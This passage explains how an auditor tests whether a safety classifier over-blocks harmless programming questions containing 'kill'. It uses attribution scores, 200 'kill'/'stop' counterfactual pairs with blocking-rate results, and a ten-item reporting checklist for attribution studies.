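When the auditor replaces both "kill" and "Python process" with mask tokens, the classifier still blocks the request, which is a sign of missingness bias. "Kill" has a positive score under all three ways of filling in the hidden words, so it is worth testing. The sign of the interaction between "kill" and "Python process" varies with the fill, so the auditor makes no claim about whether the programming context strengthens or weakens the effect of "kill".

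The auditor creates realistic pairs by collecting 200 harmless programming questions that contain "kill" and writing a second version of each with "stop". Writing pairs by hand is slow, but a language model can help. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used GPT-4o to make minimal edits to examples and test which features affected an annotator's safety labels. People still need to check that each edit leaves the rest of the meaning unchanged.

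The classifier blocks 46 of the questions with "kill" and 6 of those with "stop". In 42 pairs it blocks only the "kill" version, and in 2 pairs only the "stop" version. The blocking rate falls from 23% to 3%, a drop of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 14 to 26). The interval matters because Ferrara warns that audits of small groups often produce false alarms.

These pairs test whether the classifier blocks too much. To test whether it also misses dangerous requests, the auditor needs pairs of one safe and one unsafe input. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses such pairs to study models that judge images together with text. The text changes in 57 pairs and the image changes in 60. A good classifier should change its answer between the safe and unsafe inputs, but not when "stop" replaces "kill" in a harmless question.

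Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The auditor could fill it in as follows to report the scores computed with words from real requests.

| Item | Entry for this audit |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Classifier version and training data; log-odds of blocking |
| R2. Features and display | "kill" and "Python process"; signed scores |
| R3. Baseline or reference | Real requests from the past month |
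| R4. Value function | Conditional: replacements come from requests that match the visible words |
| R5. Sampling of masks | All four combinations |
| R6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores sum to the total; an unused word can still get credit |
| R7. Approximation and randomness | 100 replacements per mask; random seed and standard errors |
| R8. Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the classifier's weights are random |
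| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Comparison with the realistic pairs; results for reworded questions |
| R10. Known weaknesses | Some word combinations are too rare to supply good replacements |

The checklist makes the choices visible, but it has no item for the decision the audit should inform and does not require tests on realistic pairs. Several of the faithfulness measures it suggests are deletion tests, which can have the same faults as the scores. Sarpong and Commey's own credit-model example also shows how easily a source of error can go unreported. They state that there is no sampling error because the algorithm is exact, but the scores depend on a reference sample of 1,000 applicants, and another sample would give slightly different scores.

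The auditor can report that replacing "kill" with "stop" in harmless programming questions lowers this classifier's blocking rate by about 20 percentage points. The finding applies only to the version tested. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a lending model for which SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. If the company retrains its classifier, the auditor should run the 200 pairs again.
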